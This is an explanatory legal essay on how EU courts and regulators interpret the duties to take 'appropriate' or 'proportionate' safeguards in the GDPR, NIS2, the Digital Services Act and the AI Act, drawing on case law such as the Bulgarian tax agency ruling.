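# Duties to take appropriate and proportionate measures in the GDPR, NIS2 and the Digital Services Act as precedents for AI

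## Four European laws that demand adequate safeguards

Four European Union laws require companies to protect other people against a risk without specifying how much protection is enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 covers the security of personal data. The second Network and Information Security Directive (NIS2) of 2022 covers the cybersecurity of organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health care. The Digital Services Act (DSA), also of 2022, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to reduce certain risks that their services create for society. The AI Act of 2024 places a similar duty on the companies behind the most capable AI models. None of these laws sets, for example, a minimum password length, the number of moderators a platform must employ or the share of dangerous requests a chatbot must refuse.

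A provision of this kind is an open-textured duty, meaning that the legislature sets a standard and companies, regulators and courts work out case by case what it requires. They have had since 2018 to do this for the GDPR and since 2023 for the DSA. The European Commission could not begin enforcing the AI Act's duty until 2 August 2026, so the main guide to what it requires is how authorities have read the older laws. The four duties are broadly similar, but their wording differs in ways that a company's lawyers would use.

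### Why legislators write standards

Rules and standards differ mostly in when someone decides what is allowed. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, because the legislature decides beforehand how fast drivers may go. A duty to drive at a speed that suits the conditions is a standard, because somebody decides afterwards whether a particular driver went too fast on, say, a wet road.

In technology law, the best argument for broad standards over specific rules is that they remain usable as technology changes. The GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, already required "appropriate technical and organizational measures", and the phrase still works. If the directive had prescribed DES, then a leading commercial cipher, the law would have required a broken cipher within three years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that cracked a DES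 key in 56 hours.

The GDPR also applies to very different companies, from a village dentist to a cloud provider with customers in every member state. A rule strict enough for the cloud provider would be unworkable for the dentist. Companies also know their own systems, so a duty to find and treat their own risks gives the work to those who have the information. This matters most when the regulator knows little about the system. The Commission could not have listed adequate safeguards for an AI model that its developer had not yet trained.

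The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply, because every company pays for advice on what a standard means and every adjudicator has to work it out again. Rules are therefore cheaper overall where the same situation recurs thousands of times. By that reasoning, a standard suits the AI Act's duty, which falls on a small number of companies, better than the GDPR's, which falls on millions.

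These duties leave companies uncertain about how much they must do. A cautious company may spend far more than the law requires and a bold one far less, and neither finds out until an authority investigates, often after something has gone wrong. By then the investigators know which weakness the intruder used, and it looks worse in hindsight than it did among a hundred others. There is also a legal objection that people should be able to foresee what conduct will bring a penalty. The European Court of Human Rights greatly weakened this objection in *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a case about a supermarket manager who had sold products reserved for pharmacies. The court held that a law can be foreseeable enough even if people need legal advice to understand it, especially if they are professionals.

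### The words of the four duties

Article 32 of the GDPR, *Security of processing*, requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures", which can be anything from encryption to staff training, to ensure a level of security "appropriate to the risk". It applies to controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, and to processors, who handle it on their behalf. Both must consider the state of the art (the protection that proven, available methods can reach), the costs of implementation, the nature and purposes of their processing, and how likely and how severe the harm to people would be. The article lists a few example measures, including encryption and pseudonymisation (making data harder to link to a person), but requires them only "as appropriate".

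NIS2 contains a similar duty in Article 21, *Cybersecurity risk-management measures*, which requires "appropriate and proportionate technical, operational and organisational measures". Here too, cost and the state of the art must be taken into account, along with relevant European and international standards. But NIS2 is a directive, so Article 21 provides that member states "shall ensure" that organisations take these measures. Companies are bound by the national law that implements the directive, so a power company in Finland and one in Portugal are subject to different statutes.

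Article 35 of the DSA, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman in *Art. 35 DSA*, requires platforms and search engines to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures". They must tailor these to the risks found in their own Article 34 assessments and give "particular consideration" to the measures' effects on fundamental rights. The article does not mention cost, but the DSA's preamble addresses it indirectly by tying proportionality to the provider's economic capacity.

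The clause on fundamental rights has no counterpart in Article 32 or Article 21 because a filter against disinformation may remove lawful speech, a risk that encrypting a customer database does not carry. As the Oversight Board's *Reasonable proportionate and effective report* (2025) notes, Article 34 includes negative effects on fundamental rights among the risks a provider must assess, and Article 35 makes the same rights a constraint on the measures it takes in response. In principle, a platform could therefore breach Article 35 by doing too much as well as by doing too little.

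The AI Act differs from the other three laws. Article 55(1)(b), in the text that the Future of Life Institute publishes as *Article 55*, requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", without the words "appropriate", "proportionate" or "reasonable" and without any reference to cost. This is very unlikely to be an oversight, because the neighbouring points do carry qualifiers. Point (a) requires model evaluations "reflecting the state of the art", and point (d) requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

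Neither the strictest nor the most lenient reading of the duty to mitigate risks is very plausible. Under the strictest, a provider could never plead expense, while under the most lenient, any reduction in risk would be enough, because to mitigate a risk is to make it smaller. Other parts of the Act partly clarify the duty. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, a passage of the Act's preamble, describes it as continuous and gives risk-management policies as an example of how to meet it. Article 56, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, deals with codes of practice, the voluntary documents through which providers can show compliance. The measures in such a code "shall be proportionate to the risks", with regard to their severity and probability, but this requirement guides the people who draft the code. A provider that stays outside the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate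 means of compliance" under Article 55(2), and if it thinks the Commission is asking too much, it will have to rely on the general principle of proportionality.

### Proportionality

That principle is older than all four laws, and it binds the EU's institutions even when a statute doesn't mention it. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave a standard formula for it in *Fedesa* (1990), a case about a ban on hormones in livestock farming. Lawyers usually break the formula into three steps. A measure must be suitable, meaning that it can achieve its aim. It must be necessary, meaning that the authority has to choose the least burdensome of the measures that would work. Its drawbacks must also not be excessive in relation to the aim, even if no milder measure would work.

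Suppose a platform finds that its recommendation system keeps showing teenagers videos about self-harm, and it considers requiring a passport from every user. The measure is suitable if it would let the platform identify teenagers and protect them. It may not be necessary, since the platform could instead stop recommending such videos to anyone. If that did not work, the platform would still have to judge whether the gain for teenagers outweighs the loss of anonymity for every adult user. People can disagree in good faith about that balance, and much of the argument over adequate measures concerns it.

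The principle of proportionality traditionally protects private parties against public authority. If the Commission told an AI developer to withdraw a model over a risk that a simple filter would contain, the developer could challenge the demand as unnecessary, even though Article 55(1)(b) does not mention proportionality. NIS2 and the DSA also make proportionality part of the company's own duty, so the company decides first which measures are proportionate and an authority then checks the outcome. Under NIS2, the company must weigh its size, its exposure to risk, and the likelihood and severity of incidents, including their effects on society and the economy. Proportionality can therefore justify lighter safeguards or require stronger ones. A small clinic can argue that a measure costs too much for what it prevents, but an electricity grid operator cannot defend weak safeguards by pointing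 out that the clinic has the same ones.

### Duties of effort and duties of result

Lawyers in the French tradition distinguish an obligation of means, which requires proper care, from an obligation of result, which requires a particular outcome. A carrier who has promised to deliver a parcel breaks the contract if it doesn't arrive. A doctor owes the patient careful treatment but not a cure, so the patient's death doesn't by itself prove that the doctor failed to take proper care.

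The four duties mostly require effort rather than a result, though some of their wording points towards results. Article 32 of the GDPR obliges a company to "ensure" a level of security, which sounds like a result, but a level appropriate to the risk can still leave part of that risk in place. The DSA's requirement that measures be "effective" is closer to a duty of result. A platform that sincerely builds a safety tool which changes nothing has probably not met Article 35. In the AI Act, "mitigate" describes an outcome but doesn't specify how much mitigation is required. The duty to "assess" is easier to enforce, because a regulator can ask for the assessment, read it and see whether it deals with the obvious risks without first deciding how safe a model ought to be.

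An amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), made the distinction clearer in the AI Act. Article 4 of the Act had obliged companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. It now sets out a duty of effort almost explicitly, requiring companies to take measures that support such understanding and adding that they need not guarantee any specific level of it.

Another amendment comes closer to defining adequacy than anything else in the Act. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not market AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the systems have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards are no defence for systems intended to produce such material. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and also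 "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, so providers have to show that their safeguards work.

A regulator who needed a meaning for "adequate" in Article 55 could reasonably start with this preamble, although a preamble does not bind a court as an article does, and this one concerns a prohibition, not the duty on frontier models. Open wording can also help a law survive a challenge in court. The same preamble defends the prohibition as proportionate partly because a provider whose system was not built for such images owes only reasonable and adequate measures.

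### Who enforces which law

| Law | What it protects | Whom the duty binds | Who enforces it | Applies since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | The rights and freedoms of people whose data others use | Controllers and processors of any size | National data protection authorities | 25 May 2018 |
| NIS2, Article 21 | Network and information systems, and the services that depend on them | "Essential" and "important" entities | National cybersecurity authorities | 18 October 2024, through national laws |
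| DSA, Article 35 | Society, against harms such as the spread of illegal content | Very large online platforms and search engines | The Commission | Late August 2023 for the first services |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | The Commission, through its AI Office | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

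The DSA began to apply to online intermediaries in general on 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online, but the largest services had to comply some months earlier. A service counts as one of the largest if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) equates with a tenth of the EU's population. The AI Act classifies models by capability instead, and presumes that a model is in the top class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

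The DSA and the AI Act use the phrase "systemic risk" with different meanings. In the DSA, it covers a list of harms to society that arise from a very large service. The European Commission explains that in the AI Act it means large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from other models with an equivalent impact.

The more important difference is whether enforcement is national or central. Dozens of national authorities apply the GDPR and NIS2, and under the GDPR they settle their disagreements in the European Data Protection Board. The Commission alone enforces Article 35 of the DSA and Article 55 of the AI Act. There are therefore fewer decisions under the DSA than under the GDPR, but they come from the institution that will also decide cases under Article 55.

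The DSA and the AI Act, both enforced by the Commission, can also apply to the same product. When an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, or is itself one, the European Union's 2026 amending law makes the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit duties the "first point of entry" for examining it. The AI Office can still act afterwards under the AI Act. However, information that the Commission obtains under one law may be used in proceedings under the other only if the company agrees.

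### What the 2026 simplification laws changed

The wording of the four duties did not change in 2026, although the EU spent much of the year simplifying its digital legislation. For the GDPR and NIS2, this is partly because the relevant package has not become law. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on data protection, privacy and cyber incident reporting on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), but it still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Council wants to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and clarify pseudonymisation. That clarification could indirectly affect Article 32, which lists pseudonymisation as a safeguard. For cybersecurity, the package concerns how organisations report incidents, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise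 simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The package does not amend the DSA.

The AI package entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in full, leave Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act unchanged but replace Article 56(6), on codes of practice. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Article 55, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of a board of member state representatives, and publishes its assessment. The old paragraph also let the Commission formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, but the new one removes that power. Article 55(2) still refers to "an approved code of practice", which presumably now means a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

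## How "state of the art" and cost enter the test

Article 32(1) of the GDPR, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), first lists the factors that a company must take into account, including cost, and then states the aim, a level of security "appropriate to the risk". The aim refers to risk alone. A company can therefore cite cost to explain why it chose one measure over another, but it will find it harder to argue that its customers should accept more risk because security is expensive.

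A duty to take the state of the art "into account" is also weaker than a duty to comply with it. A company does not breach Article 32 merely because someone sells a better product than the one it uses, but it should know about the better product and have a reason for not buying it.

In Article 21(1) of the European Union's NIS2 directive, one sentence ties the level of security to the risk, taking into account cost and the state of the art, as Article 32 of the GDPR does. A separate sentence on proportionality mentions the organisation's size, which Article 32 does not, but leaves out cost. The preamble links cost to proportionality, which it describes as a way to avoid a "disproportionate financial and administrative burden". NIS2 also lists minimum measures, but it requires encryption and multi-factor login only "where appropriate".

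### Three levels of technical standard

Neither article defines the state of the art. The usual definition comes from German nuclear law, through the Federal Constitutional Court's decision in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). In 1972 the authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a nearby farm sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution in light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. The administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria. The Constitutional Court disagreed and upheld the statute, partly because it thought fixing rigid safety rules would be "regression at the expense of safety".

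To explain this, the judges compared three phrases that a legislature can use. "Generally recognized technical rules" are the least demanding. An authority can identify them fairly easily by finding out what most practising engineers think, but the majority lags behind the technology. The "state of the art" is stricter, because it can include a measure before most practitioners have accepted it or practice has confirmed it. The court admitted that this makes the facts harder for authorities and judges to establish. "Existing scientific knowledge", the standard for reactors, is the strictest and requires the best possible protection. An ordinary password policy falls under the first standard, while a login method that works in a university laboratory but that nobody sells falls under the third.

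Later German law seems to have softened the middle level a little. *Standardization and the state of the art*, by the German occupational safety and standardisation commission KAN, explains that two workplace safety ordinances define this level as advanced methods, with particular regard to comparable methods that have succeeded in practice. A company that rejects a month-old product because nobody has used it in practice has a better argument under these ordinances than under the Kalkar wording.

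### How experts rate a measure

The German IT security association TeleTrusT has tried to apply the middle level to cybersecurity, in a guideline written in cooperation with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In the English edition, Bartels, Barth and colleagues (2023) define the state of the art as the best-performing security measure on the market for achieving the law's aim. To classify a measure, experts answer questions about how widely specialists recognise it and how far practice has proved it. Each question has three possible answers, one for each Kalkar level, and the experts must justify their choice. The answers earn points, and the average scores place the measure on a chart of proof in practice against recognition.

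A measure with a top score on both axes belongs to the generally accepted rules, not the state of the art, because by the time everyone recognises it and has used it for years, something better may be on sale. In the typical life cycle Bartels and colleagues describe, a measure starts in research, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market and joins the generally accepted rules as it spreads. It becomes unusable once experts lose confidence in it, for example because attackers have broken it or the manufacturer no longer supports it. They therefore argue that a company must regularly compare its measures with the alternatives on the market as well as install updates.

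The scheme's weakest point is how it treats market entry. If a measure becomes state of the art on the day it goes on sale, a manufacturer can change a legal benchmark by launching a product. Elsewhere in the guideline, Bartels and colleagues also require successful testing in practice, which is sensible but doesn't quite fit their definition. They leave out cost because, they argue, only the individual company can work out whether a measure is economic for it.

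The TeleTrusT guideline has no legal force, but Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025) reports that it often features in audits, procurement and supervisory assessments, and that an updated edition came out in June 2025. TeleTrusT's *State of the art* says a new edition is intended every two years, which is a long time in cybersecurity, though the association also makes smaller revisions in between.

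### When compliance lapses, and what cost excuses

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) covers both factors in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). Article 25 of the GDPR is a related duty that requires companies to build data protection into their systems from the start. The guidelines note that Article 32 also refers to the state of the art. In a footnote, the EDPB suggests the Kalkar decision as a basis for defining the term, which gives the German scheme some standing at EU level, although the guidelines don't bind courts.

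The EDPB treats the state of the art as changing over time. A measure that once gave adequate protection may no longer do so, and a company that does not keep up can fall out of compliance without having changed anything. The state of the art also applies to organisational measures such as staff training, since poor organisation can make good technology ineffective.

The EDPB considers a measure appropriate only if it is effective. A company need not spend a disproportionate amount of money or staff time where a cheaper measure is also effective. But cost is a factor in deciding how to protect data, "rather than a ground to not implement" protection, and the processing must respect the GDPR's principles "independent of cost". Lexgo's *Data protection by design by default* quotes the 2019 consultation draft as stating more bluntly that "incapacity to bear the costs is no excuse for non-compliance".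 The final wording is gentler, but it still seems to require a company that cannot afford any effective safeguard to collect less data or give up the processing.

Article 25 requires effective implementation of all the GDPR's principles, including security. A company would therefore have a weak objection if it argued that Article 32 lists cost alongside the state of the art without ranking them, and that the guidelines concern a different article.

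### A retailer with two million customers

Suppose an online retailer has 300 employees and 2 million customer records, with names, addresses, dates of birth and past orders. It estimates that the theft of the whole database would cause harm averaging €20 per customer in fraud, wasted time and distress, or €40 million in total. It is considering three kinds of safeguard.

Multi-factor login, which asks staff for a password and a second proof of identity, would cut the yearly chance that an intruder copies the database from 3.5% to 1%. Encrypting stored data would protect against a different event, the theft of a backup, which the retailer thinks has a 1 in 500 chance each year. Encryption would be expensive because the retailer would have to rebuild an old system. Round-the-clock monitoring by an outside provider would stop half of the intruders who get past the login. The retailer's own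 team would stop 60%, but keeping two analysts on duty at all hours takes about ten people.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Expected harm avoided per year | Can the retailer decline it on cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | €40,000 | €1,000,000 | No |
| Encryption of stored data and backups | €120,000 | €80,000 | Probably not, unless something cheaper also works |
| Monitoring by an outside provider | €150,000 | €200,000 | Probably not, unless something cheaper also works |
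| Monitoring by its own team | €800,000 | €240,000 | Yes |

Multi-factor login is the easy case because it is cheap and it works. Bartels and colleagues include it among their state-of-the-art methods, along with encryption and monitoring. The retailer can decline to hire its own analysts, because the outside provider offers nearly the same protection for less than a fifth of the price, but it would struggle to justify having no monitoring at all.

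The retailer probably cannot refuse encryption on the ground that it costs €40,000 a year more than the harm it is expected to prevent. Multi-factor login does not protect a stolen backup, so without encryption anyone who had the disk could read 2 million records. The retailer can look for a cheaper way to deal with the same risk, such as encrypting only the backups or deleting the records of people who have not ordered anything for years.

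### Why the law does not simply compare cost with harm

A well-known test in American negligence law would excuse the retailer. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. By this formula, the retailer should buy multi-factor login and outside monitoring and leave its backups unencrypted. The formula is attractive because it directs money to where it prevents the most harm, and because a company can work out the answer beforehand.

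But the answer depends on how accurate the estimates are. If the chance of a stolen backup were 1 in 300 instead of 1 in 500, a difference no retailer could detect, encryption would prevent about €133,000 of harm a year and would pass the test.

The formula also fits badly with the wording of Article 32, which lists severity separately from likelihood and measures both by people's "rights and freedoms". An average of €20 obscures how severe the harm could be for a customer whose violent former partner finds out where they live. The retailer saves the €120,000, while its customers bear the risk.

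The EU's highest court has also objected to letting companies weigh cost when they secure data. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of practically everyone's communications for between six months and two years. One of the reasons was that providers could consider "economic considerations" when deciding how well to secure the records. The court traced this permission partly to the 1995 data protection directive, whose security article already mentioned cost.

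Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had reached a similar view of the national data retention law in 2010, in *Data retention unconstitutional in its present form*. It objected that the statute merely required companies to take "account" of technological development and let general considerations of economic adequacy weaken security. The court wanted a standard that is continually updated to reflect new knowledge and does not depend on freely weighing security against business interests.

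Both judgments concerned laws that forced companies to store sensitive data about a whole population, so they don't remove cost from Article 32, where the legislature expressly included it. But they suggest that cost should count for less as the data become more extensive and revealing.

A measure is still not required if its cost is far out of proportion to the risk. Bartels and colleagues report that, under German law on critical infrastructure, the expense should not be "disproportionate" to the consequences of a failure. This is a looser comparison than Hand's. The retailer's €120,000 exceeds €80,000 but is hardly disproportionate to it, whereas €8 million a year for the same backups would be. In machinery law, cost is part of the definition of state of the art. KAN cites an official guide under which a solution qualifies only if it is available at a reasonable cost, given the seriousness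 of the harm. The GDPR treats state of the art and cost as separate factors, so a safeguard can be state of the art even though a particular company has good reason not to buy it.

### When the regulated companies set the state of the art

A retailer choosing security measures can look at what dozens of vendors sell. In a young field, the few regulated companies may also be the only ones developing safeguards, so the state of the art is largely whatever they already do. If they all do little, each can say that it matches the best on the market. A company that invents a better safeguard raises the standard for itself as well as its rivals, which gives it a reason to call the invention experimental. The AI Act has this problem because Article 55 requires evaluations "reflecting the state of the art" from developers who devise many of those evaluations themselves, and the Code of Practice relies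 on the same phrase.

Part of the answer is to define the state of the art by what works best rather than by what is customary. The definitions used by TeleTrusT and the EDPB refer to the most effective measure available, so a company cannot defend weak security by showing that its competitors' security is just as weak. Judge Learned Hand reasoned similarly in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), when he held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios even though most tugs had none, because a whole industry can lag behind. But those radios were already on sale, and the argument is much less useful where nobody has yet built the better safeguard.

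KAN argues that standards bodies may not settle for the lowest common denominator when participants disagree, and must revise a standard once better technology is established. German courts accept that a published standard may lag behind good practice and do not treat it as law. The EDPB expects companies to consider recognised standards that provide a high level of protection, but requires each company to check that the measures suit its own processing. Under Article 32(3) GDPR, following an approved code of conduct is only "an element" in showing compliance.

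People who write standards can also have an interest in asking for too much. Employees of CrowdStrike, Hornetsecurity and other security vendors helped write the TeleTrusT guideline, and these vendors stand to gain if the law expects companies to buy more security products. TeleTrusT tries to control for this with anonymous scoring and public discussion.

Regulators can keep the final decision. In Germany, operators of critical infrastructure may propose a security standard for their sector, which the federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, then approves or rejects. The water sector obtained the first approval in August 2017, but Bartels and colleagues complain that it remains unclear how the sector chose its measures and what criteria the BSI used to approve them. Under NIS2, the European Commission can write detailed technical requirements itself, although it must follow European and international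 standards as far as possible. A legislature can also base the standard on current scientific knowledge, as Germany did for nuclear reactors, instead of on the industry's own products. An authority would then need staff who know the science well enough to contradict the industry.

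## The Bulgarian tax agency case and what a breach proves

In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case about Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, the Court of Justice held that a breach does not by itself prove that security measures were too weak. This matters because most disputes about security measures begin with a breach. According to the case note *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), this was the court's first judgment specifically on those requirements. The court also decided who has to prove that the measures were good enough, which probably matters more in practice.

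### The leak and the claim

On 15 July 2019, the media reported that hackers had broken into the agency's IT system and published personal data from it online. The leak affected more than 6 million people, both Bulgarians and foreigners. The data included tax and social security details, according to Law Library, the website of Ireland's barristers.

Several hundred people sued. One of them, whom the court calls VB, asked for 1,000 leva (about €510). The damage she alleged was fear that someone would misuse her data in future, or blackmail, assault or even kidnap her. The agency produced documents to show that it had taken all necessary precautions, and argued that it could not be liable for a malicious attack by outsiders.

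In November 2020, the Administrative Court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had failed to adopt security measures. It is hard to see how she could have, since the evidence was in the agency's systems and files. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice how to read the GDPR.

### Why a breach is not proof

The court first held that unauthorised access by outsiders is not enough, by itself, to show that security measures were inappropriate. The judges relied on the wording of Article 32, which leaves room for some remaining risk, and on the GDPR's preamble, which refers to mitigating risks, not eliminating them. They also relied on controllers' duty to be able to demonstrate that their measures comply, which would be pointless if a successful attack settled the question before the controller had produced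 any evidence.

The court also said that controllers must adopt measures intended to avoid any breach "in so far as it is at all possible". This phrase probably doesn't raise the standard. Read alone, it would require almost every precaution that exists, whatever the cost, but the court immediately added that judges must apply the GDPR's criteria, which include cost.

A breach can still be evidence, as the court explained a few weeks later in *BL v MediaMarktSaturn Hagen-Iserlohn GmbH* (2024). A man had bought an appliance on credit from an electronics shop in Germany. Another customer jumped the queue at the collection counter, and the staff gave that person both the appliance and the man's paperwork, which listed his employer, income and bank details. An employee recovered everything within half an hour.

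The court held that such a mistake can indicate inappropriate measures, for example if the shop had organised its work without thinking about the risk. The mistake alone does not prove that the measures were inappropriate, because the judge must also consider all the evidence that the shop offers in its defence. The German court that referred the case had already suggested sending the papers to the counter internally instead of handing them to customers, which it considered a better arrangement. A cheap alternative like that makes the shop's defence harder.

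How much a breach proves therefore depends on how it happened. A breach shows poor maintenance if the intruder used a flaw that the manufacturer had fixed a year earlier, but it shows very little about the victim's care if nobody knew about the flaw.

### How a court reviews the measures

The Court of Justice of the European Union set out a two-stage review. The judge first identifies the breach risks that the processing creates and what a breach could do to people, taking account of how likely and severe each risk is. The judge then checks whether the measures suit those risks, using the factors in Article 32, such as cost and the state of the art.

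In the Bulgarian case, the first stage would cover the fact that the agency held the tax records of millions of people, who cannot refuse to give a tax authority their data. The second would cover what the agency did to protect those records. This order prevents a company from starting with its security budget and then describing only the risks that the budget covers.

The controller has "some discretion" in choosing its measures. If two products deal adequately with a risk, the controller can pick either, and a judge who would have preferred the other has no reason to find a breach of Article 32. But the judge must look beyond the controller's intentions to the content of the measures, how the controller applied them and what effect they had in practice. For example, a sensible password policy would not satisfy Article 32 if nobody followed it.

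In an independent opinion given before the court ruled, Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella had described a balance more favourable to companies. SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties* reports that he wanted judges to weigh people's interests against the controller's economic interests and technological capacity. The court kept to the criteria in Article 32, which include the cost of implementation but not the controller's technical ability. A company that lacks the skill to protect sensitive data would therefore do better to hire someone who has it than to use that lack of skill as a defence.

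The judges also ruled that a national rule always requiring an expert report could make claims too difficult to bring. This matters for a claim of €510, since an expert could easily charge more than that. A report may also be unnecessary if, for instance, an independent authority has recently reviewed the same measures. A judge also cannot simply adopt an expert's conclusion, because people have a right to an impartial court that makes its own assessment.

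The legal scholar Maria Grazia Porcedda (2024), in *The GDPR as a cyber risk management system*, criticises leaving so much to national courts. There is no agreed catalogue of state-of-the-art measures, so judges deciding case by case may accept a safeguard, such as a company's login system, in one country and reject it in another. Porcedda proposes that member states coordinate the technical assessment at EU level, through authorities with cybersecurity expertise. This is reasonable, and it would not have to fix the legal standard permanently, because the authorities could revise their assessment as technology changed.

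### Who has to prove what

The Sofia court had expected VB to prove that the agency's security was inadequate. The Court of Justice of the European Union held instead that, in a claim for damages, the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate. The judges relied on the GDPR's principle of accountability, under which a controller must be able to demonstrate compliance. They also reasoned that controllers who bear the burden of proof have more incentive to prevent breaches, and that if victims bore it, their right to compensation would lose much of its effect. Pitruzzella had made the second point more strongly, and according to Law Library he found it almost impossible for an individual to prove that a controller's measures were inadequate.

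The claimant still has to prove damage and a causal link. It is less clear who has to prove the infringement itself. According to Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026), the Court of Justice put that burden on the claimant in *Quirin Privatbank* (2025). The law firm still accepts that the controller must present evidence that its security was appropriate. *Quirin Privatbank* and the Bulgarian ruling are probably consistent if the claimant has to show that outsiders obtained the data and the controller then has to defend its safeguards.

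An outside attack does not automatically excuse the controller, which is responsible for what criminals do if its own failure to comply with the GDPR made the attack possible. It can escape liability by proving that no failure of its own caused the damage. Suppose a company failed to encrypt its backups, but an intruder used an employee's password to steal data from the live system. The missing encryption would breach Article 32 but would have made no difference to this theft. The company would still have to explain how the intruder got the password.

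A controller also cannot avoid liability by blaming an employee. In *GP v juris GmbH* (2024), a lawyer had told a legal database company to stop using his data for marketing, but it kept sending him leaflets. The company said that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee might not have followed instructions. The court held that a controller must make sure that its staff apply its instructions correctly.

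Together, these rules reward companies that keep records. Suppose the online retailer from the earlier example chose outside monitoring over its own team, and the service misses an intruder who gets past the login. If a manager wrote down the estimates and prices at the time, the retailer can show the judge why its choice was sensible. Without that record, it has to reconstruct its reasons after the theft while the claimants point to a better option it turned down, and it is likely to lose even if its security was just as good.

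A judge needs more than a record of the decision, because the review also covers how the measures worked. The retailer would want test results and logs showing that the monitoring was running, and proof that somebody had reviewed it recently. Clyde & Co advise companies to document and regularly review their measures so that they can show the measures were appropriate before the breach, judged without hindsight.

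### Fear as damage

The Court of Justice of the European Union also held that fear of future misuse can be enough for compensation. The GDPR does not limit damage to cases where someone has already misused the data, and its preamble calls for a broad reading of "damage". But the national court must check that the fear is well founded in the claimant's circumstances. VB's worry about misuse seems reasonable because the hackers had put the data on the internet. She would probably find it harder to justify her fear of kidnapping.

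The customer in the German electronics shop had a weaker case. He feared that the stranger had copied his papers, but the referring court had established that the stranger never read the data in them. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not give a right to compensation.

Damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness to be compensated. Damages only compensate, so a careless company owes no more than a careful one for the same harm. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the Court of Justice confirmed in *Quirin Privatbank* that fear and annoyance can count as damage and that the controller's degree of fault does not affect the amount owed.

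If all 6 million people in the Bulgarian leak had received the €510 that VB wanted, the total would have exceeded €3 billion. Ireland, whose health service suffered a ransomware attack in 2021, raised this problem in the proceedings. According to Porcedda, it argued that compensating everyone affected by a public body's breach would use up limited resources that should go, among other things, to better security. The court did not cap compensation, and its main limit on mass claims is that each claimant must prove their own damage.

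Germany's Federal Court of Justice has weakened that limit by treating the mere loss of control over personal data as damage, even if it has no further consequences. Clyde & Co, writing from the defendants' side, object that the EU court treats loss of control only as a possible cause of damage, and that claimants must still show that they felt fear or annoyance. The wording of *Quirin Privatbank* supports them, but the Bulgarian judgment gives the German court some support, because it reads the GDPR's preamble as including mere loss of control among the types of damage. A German regional court has put the question to the EU court in case C-273/25, which was still pending in February 2026.

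*Brillen Rottler*, decided on 19 March 2026, made claims for damages available more widely. E+H's *Access, Abuse, Damages* reports that a breach of the right of access can itself give rise to a claim, and CMS's *CJEU on the GDPR* explains that this holds in principle for any breach of the GDPR, if the breach caused the damage. The case concerned a request for access to personal data, not a security failure, and the ruling did not change the test for security measures.

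### Is this strict liability by another route?

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The Court of Justice refused to read Article 32 that way, but one can object that the burden of proof leads to nearly the same result. After a breach, there is always some measure that would have stopped it. The company has to persuade a judge that it was reasonable to do without that measure, and it loses if the evidence is unclear.

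Pitruzzella did not entirely deny this. According to Grentzenberg, Rüdiger and Lauer, the Advocate General described the regime as "aggravated liability for presumed fault" and demanded a high standard of proof from a company seeking to escape liability. Law Library reads the opinion as a hybrid, with elements of strict liability, and concludes that it gave no clear answer. The court was firmer in *GP v juris GmbH*, where it called the regime fault-based, with the controller presumed to be at fault.

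A presumption differs from strict liability because the company can rebut it. A company that chose its measures carefully and kept the evidence has a defence, whereas under strict liability the same evidence would not help. The company also knows far more about its own security than its customers do, so it is better placed to provide evidence. This reasoning is less convincing for a small business, which may have taken sensible precautions without writing any of them down.

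In the German case that Clyde & Co criticise, the Federal Court of Justice held in November 2025 that a music streaming service had been at least slightly negligent in relying on a processor's announcement that it would delete data, without confirmation that it had done so. The service had ended its contract with the processor in 2019, and the processor had said by email that it would delete the data the next day. It moved them to a test environment instead. Someone later obtained the data, and hackers offered them for sale on the darknet from November 2022. The service did not receive confirmation of deletion until February 2023.

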